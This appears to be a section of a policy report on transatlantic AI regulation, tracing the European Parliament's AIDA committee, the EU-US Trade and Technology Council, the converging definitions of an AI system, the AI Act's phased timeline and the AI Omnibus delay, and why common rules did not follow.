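By September 2021, people already disagreed about whether the EU should wait for the United States before regulating AI. Waiting had an advantage, because two governments can fit their rules together more easily before either has passed a law. But the United States was not preparing a general AI law, so the EU might have waited indefinitely while companies put more systems on the market.

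The committee wanted the EU to agree on a strategy and a regulatory framework "soon" and then promote its law worldwide, which left less for the Americans to shape. MEPs wrote that democracies should develop norms and standards together, but they also wrote of "successfully exporting" trustworthy AI. An American official could fairly have asked whether the EU's rules were still open to negotiation.

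Progressive groups objected that Voss's draft dwelt too much on international competition. Its tone was alarming, describing a "global tech race" that had become "a fight for survival for the EU" and placing Europe "on the losing side". The committee removed all three phrases and generally wrote of "competition" instead. It also added more on fundamental rights, workers, women and minorities. It kept the long comparison with the United States and China, which its mandate all but required.

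Another dispute was about taking sides. Tudorache had favoured working with like-minded partners from the start, and he defended this approach. Taking sides risks leading rival blocs to write rival standards, which would make a worldwide agreement less likely. In the draft, Voss had largely given up on such an agreement because he thought the stakes were too high for the most powerful countries. The committee sounded less pessimistic in its final report. It called a global agreement on responsible AI "of paramount importance" and wanted the democracies to work mainly through bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD. Since China belongs to the United Nations, this was a milder way of taking sides than forming an alliance against China.

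### The votes

The committee adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. All the voting members from the EPP, the S&D, Renew and the Greens supported it, as did the two MEPs who belonged to no group. Both members of The Left voted against it. The three European Conservatives and Reformists and the three members of Identity and Democracy abstained.

The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to its summary of the text, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022). The summary repeats the committee's core argument that the EU lagged behind China and the United States and that undemocratic actors might set the standards.

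Both times, MEPs were voting on a text that also covered hospitals, farming, schools and 5G, so neither vote measures support for cooperation with the United States. Bourgeois, who had argued in November for closer ties between Parliament and Congress, was among those who abstained in committee. In the resolution's last paragraph, the committee asked Parliament's president to forward the text to the Council and the Commission, but did not ask for a copy to go to Congress.

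## Whether common rules and parliamentary oversight followed

Four days before Parliament adopted AIDA's report, U.S. Representative Jerry McNerney and the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE also called for common AI standards. McNerney, a California Democrat, chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in AI. DIGITALEUROPE represents digital companies in Europe, including American ones. Their joint statement, *Transatlantic cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2022), urged the TTC's negotiators to align AI standards and set common principles for assessing risk, both "as early as possible". They thought differences in regulation could delay or prevent joint work.

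The statement shows that at least one member of Congress shared AIDA's interest in common standards, but it does not mention AIDA. McNerney also did not call in it for legislators to have a role in the TTC. As a caucus chair, he could not commit Congress to anything, and he left the House the following January.

### What the TTC produced on AI

TTC ministers met six times, the last in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. Their main plan for AI was a joint December 2022 roadmap for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. Experts then wrote a shared glossary, and scientists from both sides began joint research on AI for extreme weather, energy and emergency response. In January 2024 the ministers endorsed the G7's voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, according to a European Commission factsheet (2024).

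At Leuven, the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to set up a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) describes the dialogue as a way to carry out the roadmap and "minimize divergence as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" left each government free to decide how much divergence it wanted.

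None of this obliged companies to do anything. The ministers had no result to report on AI comparable to the TTC's work on charging heavy electric lorries, where it helped the two sides recognise the same international standards. That should spare manufacturers from designing separate equipment for each market.

In 2024, *Adaptation or Atrophy*, by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, concluded that the TTC had "mostly failed to produce any groundbreaking results" but valued it as a bridge between officials. This seems fair for AI, though the TTC's founders had never promised much. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S.-EU Collaboration on Trade Issues Has Yet to Yield Substantial Deliverables* notes that the founders wanted regulatory convergence only "where possible".

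Senior EU and US officials met again on 16 September 2024 and stressed the importance of continuing to work together on AI (European Commission, *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation*, 2024). That appears to have been the TTC's last senior-level meeting, though neither side seems to have announced the council's end. By March 2025 the Polish Institute of International Affairs expected the council to matter less under Donald Trump (*Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, 2025).

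### A worked example: what counts as an AI system

The definition of AI shows how far regulatory convergence went. It determines which products an AI law covers, and a company selling in two markets would prefer that both use the same definition.

The United States and the EU started with fairly similar definitions of AI. In January 2021, Congress adopted a definition that appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). It covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Three months later, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act also referred to human-defined objectives, but it added a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, that a product had to use to count as AI.

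In May 2023, experts from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published their first glossary, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They defined 65 terms, including "data poisoning", but left 41 others "pending", mostly because legislators were still debating them. The pending terms included "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm" and "provider", which would help decide which companies had to obey the law. The experts explained that they did not want to interfere with legislation and were not seeking "total alignment between the two legal systems".

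In November 2023 the OECD revised its own definition. The new version no longer required humans to define a system's objectives and added "content" to the possible outputs, so it better suited systems that write text or make images. EU legislators dropped the Commission's list of techniques and used nearly the same wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, they wanted a definition close to the work of international organisations to "facilitate international convergence". The TTC's experts copied the OECD's wording into their second edition in April 2024, when they added 13 terms and amended 24.

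The glossary of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council and the final law, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 3*, now define an AI system in almost the same words. Both describe a machine-based system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. In his draft, Voss had asked for alignment with the OECD, but nothing shows that AIDA influenced the choice of wording.

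American law kept the older definition. The definition in the 2024 edition of the US Code still required human-defined objectives and did not list content among the outputs. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same definition.

Even with identical definitions of AI, the EU and the United States would have had different rules. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is an AI system under both definitions. The EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk, so a company that sells it will have to meet a set of legal requirements. The US definition belongs to a chapter that sets up research institutes, advisory bodies and government programmes, and it places no similar duties on the company.

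The two sides made less progress on defining "risk". The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The TTC's second glossary has no entry for the term, although the ministers who met at Leuven that week reaffirmed their commitment to a "risk-based approach".

### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and assisting in surgery, are legal but carry the heaviest obligations. Some other systems only have to be transparent, such as by labelling what they generate, and most have no new obligations. EU legislators also added a chapter that was not in the Commission's 2021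 proposal, covering general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

Most of the law now applies, but the rules for high-risk systems do not.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most of the provisions on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
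| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; transparency rules for certain generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

The last two dates come from the AI Omnibus, which the EU's legislators signed on 8 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original law would have required companies selling stand-alone high-risk systems to comply from August 2026.

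One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, the tool Tudorache had hoped would bring the two sides together. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

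In its final report, AIDA said the EU should give priority to its own standards. But for most of the TTC's existence, American officials had no finished European standards to compare with their own.

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice that does not give companies the same presumption. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. American developers can therefore follow European rules without any agreement between governments. AIDA had hoped both that the EU would set standards for others and that it would write them with Washington, and this outcome fits the first hope better.

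### US federal policy

The Biden administration moved towards the EU's position for a while. In 2023, Biden issued an executive order directing federal agencies to promote safe AI and protect people's rights, and his administration opened the AI Safety Institute. But any later president could revoke the order.

In early 2024, some US officials told a group of MEPs visiting Washington that the order would be hard to undo, partly because it had created chief AI officers throughout the government. The German Marshall Fund's account of the tour, *Tech Policy in Transition*, lists as its first takeaway that the order might be "stickier" than expected. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but his administration kept the chief AI officers.

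In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear whether its dialogue with the EU's AI Office continued. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

By late 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on AI. Federal policy rested on executive orders, export controls and largely voluntary testing of advanced models before release. This was more government involvement than Trump's first orders had suggested, but it mainly concerned national security. It did little to protect people rejected for a job or a loan by an algorithm, as the AI Act is meant to do.

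### Personal data

The two sides did reach an agreement on data transfers. In October 2022 Biden limited American surveillance to what was "necessary" and "proportionate", and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. These changes addressed the two main objections in the Schrems II judgment. In July 2023 the Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which replaced Privacy Shield and, like it, relies on pledges by companies.

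Parliament thought the American safeguards still fell short, and in May 2023 it had urged the Commission not to approve the framework. This position was consistent with AIDA's demand for full compliance with the judgment. Parliament had no veto, and the Commission approved the framework.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the decision in court. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the framework's two predecessors. The General Court had assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, before Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in American intelligence work. Their removal left the board without enough members to function fully. The framework was still in force at the end of 2025, with the appeal pending. Its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

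### The missing parliamentary side of the TTC

The TTC never seems to have gained a formal parliamentary component. Cabinet members and commissioners ran the Leuven meeting, and senior officials ran the one in September 2024. Businesses, unions and civil society groups did take part in events alongside the ministerial meetings, and a Trade and Labour Dialogue brought unions and employers together. At the September meeting, the officials promised to take account of "stakeholders' views" but did not mention elected legislators.

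In a resolution on AI and trade of 20 May 2026, MEPs were still calling for Parliament's "enhanced inclusion in Trade and Technology Councils". They did not single out the American council, and the EU also has one with India, but the request suggests that they were unhappy with the role they had.

The same resolution, the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), also shows how the idea of like-minded partners had changed. MEPs still wanted a coalition of such partners to agree on high standards for AI, and still warned that diverging rules would raise the cost of trade. But while AIDA's report had presented the United States as a partner in writing the rules for AI, the resolution explicitly mentioned EU-US cooperation only on critical raw materials.

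Without a place in the TTC, MEPs continued to use the channels they already had: the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue and committee visits.

### How Washington received later visitors

At least one MEP found the Americans open and welcoming in November 2021. Seven members of the internal market committee (IMCO) had a different experience when they visited from 24 to 28 February 2025. The committee's chair, the German Green Anna Cavazzini, complained of "aggressive communication by US lawmakers and the Trump administration" against the EU's technology rules, according to La Rocca (2025), in *European digital sector under attack in Washington*. She also called the removal of American safeguards on AI "very worrisome".

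The visit came at a bad time, as Trump had just announced 25% tariffs on European goods and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had cancelled a meeting with the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. The delegation included Andreas Schwab and Christel Schaldemose, who had steered the EU's two main laws on digital platforms through Parliament. They met Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee and one of the most prominent American critics of those laws.

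The meetings may have been more civil than the public argument. According to Stieffatre's *Several MEPs in Washington to defend European regulation*, Cavazzini also called the talks "constructive" and said the Americans were open to understanding the Digital Markets Act better. She blamed the hostility mostly on the largest technology companies and said that smaller American firms had benefited from the law. As with AIDA's visit, this account comes from the European side.

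A year later, from 17 to 19 February 2026, another special committee visited Washington and New York. Its subject was the "European Democracy Shield", the EU's plan to protect elections and public debate from foreign interference. The European Parliament's *Reinforcing transatlantic cooperation and addressing common digital challenges* (2026) describes "productive discussions" with the Justice Department and the FBI about cyber-defence and hybrid threats, such as sabotage combined with disinformation. The seven MEPs, again including Schaldemose, also discussed EU digital law with senior staff of Jordan's committee. The press release does not describe how that discussion went, but the delegation's chair, Nathalie Loiseau, said they had come to "insist on the importance of our sovereign choices".

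This sounds friendlier than in 2025, probably partly because foreign hackers are an easier topic for Europeans and the FBI than rules for American companies. AI came up mainly in New York, where MEPs discussed it with United Nations officials.

In March 2026 the chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States and the foreign affairs committee's rapporteur on EU-US relations spent two days in Washington. They met members of Congress and the US Trade Representative. The European Parliament's *Delegation visit to Washington D.C. to meet Congress Members and stakeholders* (2026) lists Ukraine, the Middle East, trade and critical raw materials among the subjects, but does not list AI.

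### Why common rules did not follow

One explanation is that American politics changed. The TTC was a Biden administration project and has apparently not met since Trump returned to office. Trump also revoked Biden's order on AI, and his administration began attacking European technology laws that Biden's had mostly discussed in working groups. On this view, AIDA's members were reasonable to seek cooperation in 2021 but unlucky in the result of the 2024 election.

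The other explanation is that the two approaches had always been too far apart. Leitão-Marques had seen the distance between their legal instruments in 2021. At the start of 2024, while Biden was still in office, the Washington think tank CEPA described the two sides as "moving at different speeds on tech regulation". *China's shadow loomed over sixth EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (Armangau, 2024) reported that they also had unresolved disputes ahead of the Leuven meeting. Congress had shown little sign of passing a law like the AI Act. When the MEPs on the 2024 tour asked congressional staff about the 315 technology, science and communications bills then before Congress, the staff doubted that any would pass.

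The change of president is a good explanation for the end of the meetings and the hostility in 2025, but not for the modest results before then. The TTC had more than three years under a friendly administration, and on AI it produced a roadmap, a glossary, some joint research and a promise of further dialogue. If a Democrat had won in 2024, the council would probably have kept meeting and the two AI offices might have developed common tests, but binding American rules would still have needed Congress to pass them.

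The EU changed too, postponing its strictest rules through its own legislation, the AI Omnibus. This temporarily narrowed the practical gap with the United States. The EU gave mostly European reasons for the delay, such as missing standards and slow preparations in the member states.
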